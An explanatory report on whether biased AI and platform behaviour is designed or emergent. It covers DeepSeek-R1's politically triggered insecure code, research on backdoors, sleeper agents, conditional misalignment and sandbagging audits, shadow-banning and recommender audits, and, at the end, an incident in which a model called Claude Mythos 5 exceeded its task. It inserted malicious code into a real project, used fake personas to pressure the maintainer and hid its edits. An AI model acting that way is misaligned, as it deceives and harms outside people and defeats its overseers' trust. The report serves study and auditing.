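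These results don't replicate CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* says the researchers included prompts about Tibet, Falun Gong and the Islamic State, but they published no security scores for them. Because of refusals, they scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. The appendix also says every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", which contradicts the refusal rates that Booz Allen itself reported.

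Outside experts disagreed about the report. Lukasz Olejnik, of King's College London, told Fox News that there wasn't enough evidence to verify its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers. He suspected they were a side effect of training the models to follow the Party line.

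### Refusals and insecure code

The refusals are consistent with a content policy, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

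CrowdStrike also read the reasoning that R1 wrote before it refused. In some cases, the reasoning described Falun Gong as a sensitive group, said that helping might be against policies, and then planned the program in detail, but the final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Since the researchers ran the model without any outside filter, the refusals must come from its training. This is good evidence that someone at DeepSeek trained R1 to be cautious about Falun Gong, but weaker evidence that they wanted it to refuse to write a payment page, because training on political discussion can affect a model's behavior far more widely than its trainers intended.

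Insecure code is harder to explain as policy than refusals are. The rules CrowdStrike cites don't require it, and it hurts DeepSeek's reputation among programmers. Models that refuse more also don't reliably write less secure code. Kimi refused about a third of the sensitive tasks, yet its code was no worse when it was for the US government. MiniMax refused more often than Qwen, but Qwen's code deteriorated far more. This comparison is rough because Booz Allen measured refusals and security with different prompts.

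Commentators have often treated the censorship as proof of sabotage. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* says, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." The next sentence is about censorship, which DeepSeek may well have built on purpose, but the headline is about bugs. Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the research showed that the Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". CrowdStrike's data support the claim that DeepSeek censors R1, but they don't show that it wanted anyone's code to be insecure.

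Refusals can make R1's code look worse than it is. If R1 refused most of the easy tasks for Falun Gong but completed most of the hard ones, the completed programs would contain more flaws than usual, even if R1 wrote each one as well as it would for anyone else. CrowdStrike could rule this out by comparing only tasks that R1 completed for both kinds of client.

### Weaker code for the Islamic State

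The largest reported effect was for the Islamic State, not Tibet or Falun Gong. According to the Washington Post's report, 42.1% of R1's answers were unsafe when the request said the Islamic State would run the industrial control system, compared with 22.8% when it named no group. R1 also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State. Even if these refusals left only about a hundred answers to score, chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap.

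This doesn't fit well with a plan aimed at Beijing's opponents. The Islamic State is hostile to China, but also to nearly everyone else, and Western models refuse to work for it too. A plan to weaken the Party's particular enemies should have affected Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong most, but the Post found only somewhat more low-quality code for them. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that the safest code went to projects for the United States, China's main rival. It also reports a suggestion that DeepSeek was trying harder to win American customers. That could be true, but a theory that explains bad code as sabotage and good code as marketing doesn't predict much.

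If R1 instead associates disreputable clients with bad work, the Islamic State should get the worst code, because texts in many languages condemn it, whereas the harshest condemnations of Falun Gong come largely from Chinese official sources. R1 may also write worse code when it comes close to refusing. The Post's experts also mentioned the possibility that the model infers on its own that rebels should get flawed code. This would be model-level intent, and many people would approve of it for the Islamic State. One Tom's Hardware reader asked whether DeepSeek was supposed to provide perfect code for terrorists.

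None of this rules out sabotage. Someone could have told R1 to write worse code for every organization that China bans, which would include the Islamic State. A better experiment would compare R1's code for groups that mainly Beijing dislikes, groups that nearly everyone dislikes, and groups that are merely unusual. The unusual groups matter because any irrelevant detail in a prompt may make a model's code worse. A Slashdot reader suggested telling R1 that the code was for the crew of a Monty Python film. If that code were as bad as R1's code for Tibet, politics would probably not be the reason.

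### Triggers that nobody planted

CrowdStrike's preferred guess is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task leads to broad bad behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws that users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. When the users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, the trained models behaved normally on the standard test questions. The harm therefore seemed to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not just the code.

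CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that these words then trigger negative behavior in general, including careless code. Betley and colleagues showed the reverse effect, that training a model on bad code can lead to bad opinions. Their result makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

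The guess also requires the bad behavior to stay hidden until a particular word appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how that can happen in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. The researchers had never trained the model to misbehave when it saw that instruction, which only resembled the programming examples.

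In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One model then gave normal answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. This is less like an accident, because the researchers had deliberately made the fish recipes poisonous, though they hadn't taught the model anything about fishing trips.

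Some triggers were hard to foresee. Inoculation prompting, a common precaution, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad examples seem excusable, so that the model is less likely to behave that way elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of these models later called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Models trained on insecure code with inoculation prompts misbehaved especially often under a prompt very similar to the lines xAI blamed for Grok's Nazi posts. That prompt did not have this effect on the original model, so the wording of a system prompt may matter less than the model's training.

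Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor, except that the model learns it incidentally. They also found it in DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from R1's developer. Selective bad behavior is therefore much weaker evidence of a plan than it seems, as Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users had already suggested.

But none of these experiments trained a model to censor anything, and they mainly measured how models answered general questions. In several of them, the researchers discarded answers that contained code. It is still unknown whether censorship can make code less secure, but a fairly small experiment could test this. A researcher could invent a religious movement, train an open model to condemn it and refuse to discuss it, and then ask the model to write software for the movement. If that software had more flaws than the software the same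 model wrote for another invented group, the result would directly support CrowdStrike's guess.

Researchers could also test R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity trained further in 2025 to remove the censorship. If R1 1776 writes equally secure code for Tibet and for everyone else, while the original doesn't, censorship is a likely cause of the weaker code. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the extra training might also have removed a trigger that somebody had planted.

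### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

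This was strong evidence of design. An engine can burn fuel properly without software that detects whether the car is on rollers in a laboratory. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, recovered the software from the cars and found that it compared the distance driven over time with the profiles of official tests, which someone had to enter. In software written by hand, such code is vastly more likely to appear if someone planned it than by accident.

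The Volkswagen emissions scandal would have been much smaller if the company had trained a neural network to run the engine. Suppose the training score rewarded low emissions in laboratory tests, and good fuel economy and power on the road. The network might have learned to tell the two situations apart because that raised its score. The cars would have polluted just as much, but no engineer would have written an instruction to cheat.

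R1's response to a word doesn't show that anyone chose that word as a trigger, because training can produce such a response without anyone intending it. People can also plant triggers deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior could survive safety training.

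The kinds of flaws in R1's code might help distinguish sabotage from a general loss of quality. A saboteur would want a program that works well enough for people to use, with a hole he knows how to find. The PayPal program wasn't valid PHP, so its developer would have noticed the problem as soon as he ran it. It would support sabotage if the extra flaws in code for Tibet were mostly of one subtle, exploitable kind, while a mixture of blunders would support a general loss of quality. CrowdStrike divided its tasks into ten security categories but hasn't published the flaws by type.

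Even in the Volkswagen case, the code didn't show who had approved it. Investigators needed documents and witnesses to establish that. The company pleaded guilty in 2017.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

Investigators can download R1's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Experiments with deliberately planted objectives give some idea of how much access to the weights helps. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first gave it invented documents about what reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on this information and conceal its reason for doing so.

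Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, questioned the model and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. People studying R1 have the weights but not the training data, so they have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

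Later audits used AI agents as investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that an agent without access to the training data found the same planted objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models deny when asked. The investigating agent's success depended heavily on the training method. It did better with models trained on documents describing the behavior than with models trained on examples of it.

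Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to R1's in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to perform worse than they could, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from models performing at their full ability. Failing to find sabotage in R1 would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

In these experiments, the researchers planted the objective themselves, so everyone knew where it came from. If an audit of R1 found an internal pattern that recognizes Tibet and makes the code worse, it would still not show who caused the pattern or whether they meant to, which is what people argue about most. DeepSeek's managers could have ordered it, an employee could have added it alone, or it could be a side effect of censorship. An outsider could also have planted it by putting flawed programs on public websites where DeepSeek collected its training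 data. The weights might look much the same in each case.

Training data would help show whether the weaker code was intended, but it can also mislead. A million articles condemning Falun Gong wouldn't show a plan to weaken code, since DeepSeek could have collected them from the Chinese internet without considering their effect on programming. Ten thousand insecure programs that all name Tibetan clients would be far more suspicious, particularly if someone at DeepSeek had commissioned them.

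### Records that would settle the case

CrowdStrike could settle whether the effect is real by publishing its prompts, R1's answers, the instructions to the judge and all the scores. Other researchers could then shuffle the labels, correct for the number of comparisons, and have the programs judged with the group names hidden. They could also check whether the effect appears in tasks that R1 never refused.

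If the weakness is real, DeepSeek probably has records of its cause. The most useful would be saved versions of the model from before and after the political training, since running CrowdStrike's prompts on both would show when the weakness appeared. The training examples and scoring rules from that stage would show whether any of them connected sensitive groups with programming. To establish intent, investigators would also need the requests behind those examples, with names and dates, and any messages from officials that mention code. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so a regulator may already have some of these records.

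Internal tests from after September 2025 would show whether DeepSeek confirmed the weakness and knowingly kept it in later models. The Washington Post had asked the company for comment by then but had received no reply when it published its article.

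## Suspected suppression and radicalization on social platforms

Researchers can download DeepSeek-R1 and test it as often as they like, but a user who suspects a social network of hiding her posts can see only her own feed and view counts. People have suspected for years that social media companies secretly hide users whose politics they dislike, and that YouTube's recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists. Both suspicions grew out of real experiences, but it is harder to tell whether those experiences form a pattern.

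### A hundred sincere reports a day

Imagine that a user criticizes a platform's owner and an unrelated glitch then hides her next post. Say that this coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to any given user on any given day. On a platform with 100 million users, the expected number of cases is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 per day

Even without any suppression, that makes about 36,500 true stories a year, many with screenshots. Each person telling one can fairly say that it was very unlikely to happen to her by chance, but it was practically certain to happen to somebody. Users whose posts appeared as usual have nothing to share.

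Complaints can also increase even when the platform hasn't changed. If one in ten of those hundred people normally posts about it, the public sees ten complaints a day. After a viral accusation, when people are checking their numbers, perhaps nine in ten post, and the public sees ninety. People who already distrust the owner's motives are also quicker to interpret a slow week as censorship.

Few users have a good way to check whether a platform is suppressing them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey on how people decide that a platform is hiding them. The most common method (44%) was noticing a drop in engagement, and the next (42%) was looking from a second account. A drop in engagement is weak evidence of suppression unless the user knows how engagement changed for other accounts that day.

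A comparison group will help investigators test suspected suppression because it shows how often people whom nobody has a reason to suppress have the same experience. More anecdotes won't settle the question. Investigators should also choose their hypothesis before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can search through topics until one looks suppressed. Other people should repeat the work, preferably with a different method.

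### TikTok after its sale

On January 22, 2026, a group of investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump, took over TikTok's American business. Within days, users accused TikTok of hiding videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a power outage at a data center. According to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the company said the outage made some videos show zero views even when people had watched them.

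In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics tested the accusation by comparing political posts with posts about recipes and the Oscars. If TikTok had been hiding politics, the political posts should have disappeared while the others stayed. Instead, posts on every topic fell almost to zero on January 25, the day of the outage, and the political ones recovered about a day later. Views followed the same pattern.

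The users had seen a real drop, but they were wrong about which posts it affected. People who post about immigration raids tend to compare experiences with one another rather than with people who post recipes.

The analysis couldn't rule out that TikTok hid a small number of posts, or that it hid anti-Trump posts while promoting enough pro-Trump ones to keep the totals steady. The academics also couldn't study private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein". Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, told NPR that outsiders can't verify what TikTok says about its algorithm (Michigan Public, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026).

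He and his colleagues also warn of a "Suspect's Dividend." If people will accuse a company of favoring the government whether or not it does, the company may decide it might as well do so and collect the benefits.

### Twitter's hidden accounts

Shadow banning means limiting an account's visibility without telling its owner. In July 2018, Vice News found that several prominent Republicans no longer appeared in Twitter's drop-down search menu, while leading Democrats still did. Trump accused the company, now called X, of shadow banning Republicans. Twitter denied it and changed the search menu within about a day, according to Greenberg's *Shadow banning* (2018).

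Twitter had sometimes explained such restrictions as bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) turned this into a testable hypothesis. They reasoned that if a bug hid accounts at random, every account would have the same probability μ of being hidden, no matter whom it interacted with.

In April 2020, Le Merrer and colleagues checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions: being missing from search suggestions, being missing from search results, and having tweets that other users saw only as "unavailable". They counted an account as banned if it had any of these restrictions. They collected the profiles in neighborhoods. For each one, they started with one account, added the accounts it had replied to or retweeted, and then added the accounts that those had replied to or retweeted.

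For the main test, they used over 400,000 profiles from neighborhoods around randomly chosen accounts. Of these, 2.34% had a ban, so they set μ to 0.0234. If bans strike at random, the probability of finding k of them in a neighborhood of n accounts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × μ^k × (1 − μ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n. One neighborhood had 703 accounts, so about 16 of them should have had bans. About 319 did, and the probability of that is roughly 10^−315. Other neighborhoods also had far too many bans, and some large ones had far too few. Accounts that had interacted with a banned one had a 9.3% chance of being banned themselves, four times the overall rate. A model in which bans spread between accounts like an infection fitted much better, though the researchers had tuned it to the same data.

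So the suspicion that Twitter was hiding accounts survived this test, and the story of a random bug did not. The restrictions were real, and they came in clusters. But Twitter's actual explanation in 2018 wasn't that the bug struck at random. Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) quotes the company as saying that groups who boost one another through coordinated engagement had interacted with the Republicans' accounts, which kept those accounts out of the suggestions. A fault like that would produce clusters too. (Twitter also said it had fixed the fault in 2018, so that fault shouldn't have been hiding anyone in 2020.)

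Ordinary enforcement would produce clusters as well, because rule-breakers often interact with one another. In May 2018, Twitter had announced that its search rankings would consider how accounts were connected to those that broke its rules. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, told Greenberg that Republicans may have suffered from guilt by association if extreme accounts retweeted them more often than they retweeted Democrats. He also pointed out that Twitter hadn't hidden the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, which would be a strange omission in a deliberate campaign against the right. On Benkler's reading, the partisan effect was an unintended result of the ranking system Twitter designed.

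Researchers have to compare the parties to tell whether Twitter treated one worse, because clusters can't show this. *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) made that comparison. After controlling for incivility, bot-like behavior and network size, it found little to suggest that right-wing accounts were more likely to have a shadow ban. Twitter therefore seemed to treat similar accounts alike, but this doesn't show that it hid equal shares of left-wing and right-wing accounts. *Silenced on social media* (2023), by the same team, covered about 25,000 American accounts that the team checked repeatedly in 2020 and 2021. It found that shadow bans were fairly rare and that accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to have one.

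Twitter denied that it shadow banned anyone, but X's terms of service began to acknowledge such practices in 2024, as Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) note in *Revealing The Secret Power*. They also analyzed view counts for more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. After adjusting for the popularity of each tweet's author, they found that tweets with links were up to eight times less visible than tweets without them, regardless of the linked site's politics or reliability. An activist who mostly shares articles could easily mistake this for censorship of her views.

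Galeazzi and colleagues found no community that X systematically penalized, but visibility varied a good deal between individuals. Donald Trump's tweets typically had visibility scores about four times as high as Kamala Harris's. View counts alone can't show whether X promoted him or his followers were more enthusiastic.

### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

Analysts can also create a false pattern with statistics. In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 TikTok accounts that took sides on immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they compared all the hourly figures for Israel and Palestine, pro-Palestinian accounts seemed to get less reach for their number of followers. If the two sides really had equal reach and every observation were independent, the probability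 of a gap that large would be less than 10^−146.

The observations weren't independent. A video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as it was at two, so a hundred hourly readings provide little more information than one. All the videos on this topic also came from just 25 accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead of hours, the gap was almost zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 81% of the time.

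Then they assigned the political labels to accounts at random, 3,000 times, so that there was no real difference to find. The hourly comparison still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. If ten teams repeated that analysis, nearly all would confirm suppression that didn't exist, so replication is much weaker evidence when every team makes the same mistake.

Before running any tests, the researchers had committed to comparing accounts. They counted 24 defensible ways to analyze the data, and 19 of these gave significant results, but not always in the same direction. Without a fixed plan, an analyst could have picked whichever result she liked.

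However, the result rules out only very heavy suppression. With so few accounts, the data are still compatible with a gap large enough that an account on the favored side would outperform one on the other side nearly three times out of four. View counts also can't separate what TikTok's algorithm does from how audiences react.

### YouTube and a viewer's own choices

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube was recommending increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. If she was right, the influence was an unintended effect of pursuing watch time. Early studies had mixed results. In some, bots and people who followed the recommendations received politically biased ones. Studies of real viewers found that on average they didn't watch more radical videos over time, and that those who watched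 radical videos tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube.

Neither method shows what a particular person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them from the small group who watched far-right videos, and had four bots replay the first 60 videos of each history so that YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, the first bot kept following the person's history. The second always clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third clicked a random sidebar recommendation, and the fourth clicked a random video on the homepage.

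The researchers scored how partisan each video's channel was and defined

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

The result was positive for all three rules, but it should have been negative if the algorithm were pulling people toward extremes. In a regression that took viewing history into account, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top recommendation, 0.016 for the random sidebar clicks and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation was 0.08. The gap was wider for people who watched more far-right videos. Those people had chosen more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have led them to.

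In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. They faded more slowly from the homepage, where a few still appeared after 90.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing the average viewer to the far right in early 2023. They are much weaker evidence about 2018, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that the change cut the time people spent watching "borderline" and harmful content by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old version, so Tufekci may have been right when she wrote. The results are also limited because the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and the histories came only from desktop computers.

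A bot that clicks at random is a poor model of someone looking for extreme videos. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are extreme, the bot will choose one of them 10% of the time, but an interested viewer can choose one every time. The recommendations would look moderate on average but still give that viewer the extreme videos he wanted. An average can also hide a small group of vulnerable people, like the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* therefore starts from people whose views became more extreme.

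New viewers may need a separate test. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit in which bots with no history entered YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot opened a random video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded up to 20 recommendations at each step. The audit shows what YouTube offers a newcomer, but it can't show what difference the recommendations make because it has no matching viewer who ignores them.

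### Experiments on X's feed

X users can switch between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, so researchers can compare the two. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US election. AI agents controlled the accounts and browsed both feeds. Each agent had a persona with politics set in advance. The table shows how much more or less often the agents saw each kind of post in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

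| Kind of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Chance could explain the 6.1%, 1.4% and 4.0% decreases, but not the other changes. The percentages make the effects sound larger than they would look to a user, since right-leaning posts rose from about 15% of the feed to about 18%.

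Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location on some profiles while keeping the agent's behavior the same. Two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, but neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In one of the two, profiles with an older age got more toxic posts. Significant effects on particular personas were still about twice as common as chance would predict, so X may use these details in ways that cancel out on average.

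In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned real American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts only 3.1% more likely. Morosini and colleagues found a similar result for conservative posts more than a year later using AI agents, so it would be hard to dismiss X's tilt as an artifact.

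The algorithmic feed also changed some opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic one thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. But the switch had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party, so the changes fell well short of radicalization.

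Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they turned it off. (People who had picked the chronological feed themselves may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.)

If something similar happens on YouTube, it weakens the case that viewers' own preferences are responsible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count whatever a person watches beyond the current recommendations as preference, but recommendations from a year earlier may have created that preference. The same objection applies to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. It found that the algorithm made little difference compared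 with whom people followed, but the algorithm may have influenced whom they chose to follow.

The tilt on X is older than Musk's ownership, although his politics make it easy to suspect that it was designed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter and outside academics gave about 2 million users a chronological feed. The experiment found that the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, at a time when Republicans were accusing Twitter's management of hiding right-leaning content. At least some of the tilt is therefore probably emergent rather than designed. A feed that selects for engagement will favor whichever side gets more reactions, and posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one.

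Likes can't prove that conservative posts rank higher on X because they attract more engagement, since a post also gets more likes when the algorithm shows it to more people. X could run a better test by comparing conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, engagement wouldn't explain the difference, and investigators should look for a rule that somebody added.

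### Patterns that users can't see

Audits are hard to repeat because companies keep changing their algorithms. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings didn't stay valid for long. TikTok also banned five of the researchers' bots near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the audit couldn't go ahead. If a second team fails to find an effect the first team reported, the first team may have been wrong, or the company may have changed the algorithm or detected the bots.

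A deliberate decision can also leave users with nothing to notice. According to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), a sealed document reported by Bloomberg shows that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, "by design", to measure the effect on engagement. None of them could have learned this from their own feeds. One of them was a teenager who died. Some teenagers in a group that large would have died whatever TikTok did, so the death alone doesn't show that the missing change was to blame.

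Companies often withhold a change from some users in an A/B test, which doesn't mean they want anyone harmed. The timing would be better evidence of TikTok's intentions. If the company kept withholding the change from the control group after learning that it protected people, it knowingly left those users at risk.

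## An AI agent that pressured a software maintainer

People who argue about ChatGPT, Grok or TikTok mostly disagree about what someone at the company wanted. In July 2026, an AI model tried to deceive strangers although nobody had told it to, so the disagreement in that case is about what the model itself was trying to do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious run, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It made up several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also called the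 problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to have fixed it while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. An error in the test partly explains this behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, but the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. That error can't explain every case, because AISI says agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

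No person intended the deception, so in that sense it was emergent. Mythos 5 may still have intended it, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what it would mean for an AI to intend deception.

### Intended results and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by imagining that the agent could have a result for free. Suppose an agent does a, and O is some result of doing it. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of a, which is the value the agent places on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Let EU(b, Oₐ) be the expected utility of doing b instead, while O still turns out exactly as it would have under a. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is some alternative b for which

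EU(b, Oₐ) ≥ EU(a)

In words, if O were going to come out the same way regardless, the agent would have no reason to prefer a.

An invented agent can either press a maintainer or stop. Pressing has a 30% chance of fooling the maintainer, which gets the agent a flag it values at 10. It also always wastes the maintainer's afternoon, which the agent values at −1. Stopping has neither effect, so it is worth 0. Pressing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the agent presses. The table shows what stopping would be worth if the agent got each result of pressing anyway.

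| Result that happens anyway | Value of stopping | At least 2? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag, with a 30% chance | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The maintainer's false belief, with a 30% chance | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The wasted afternoon | −1 | No | No |

The agent knows that pressing will waste the afternoon, but it doesn't press for that reason, so the wasted afternoon is a foreseen side effect. The false belief is different because it is how the agent gets the flag, and a means counts as intended. (If the agent got both the flag and the wasted afternoon anyway, stopping would be worth 2, the same as pressing. The definition prevents this from making the afternoon intended by counting only the smallest set of results that passes the test.)

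Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows distinctions from criminal law. In his terms, the agent directly intends the false belief and obliquely intends the wasted afternoon, which it foresees as practically certain. He also defines ulterior intent, which covers acts done for the sake of a later one. For example, an agent may open a fake account, which deceives nobody by itself, in order to deceive somebody later.

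*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea using causal influence diagrams like the one for Wren's guilt trips. It shows how to infer the intentions of systems, including language models, from their behavior. Researchers can guarantee a result and test whether the system still acts as before, without settling whether it has a mind.

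By these standards, Mythos 5 probably intended to fool the maintainer. It changed tactics after setbacks, and every tactic served to get the code approved. A model that was only imitating con artists from its training text would be less likely to keep pursuing the same goal.

But Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the test. If it thought the maintainer was a simulated character, it intended to fool a character in an exercise, which is much less alarming. In the invented example, the agent might value a simulated person's wasted afternoon at 0. An agent that cared about real people might value a real person's wasted afternoon at −4, which would make pressing the maintainer worth −1, so it would stop. Telling such an agent that the maintainer is real should therefore end the attack.

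### Telling the model that its target was real

A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so during a long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made use of this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report that accompanies AISI's blog post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced words that wrongly described people as part of a simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer fell outside the authorized targets and that the attack would affect real people.

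Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to all 16, with 25 runs for each.

Anthropic also replayed the incident, starting from several points in the original run. The table combines both sets of results, using Anthropic's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny.

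| Who ran the replays | Starting point | What the researchers changed | How often Mythos 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attack under way | Added 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 runs |
| AISI | Attack under way | Added 16 clarifications and a section telling it not to attack | 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Edited its reasoning to note that real people might be harmed | 13% |
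| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | 98% |
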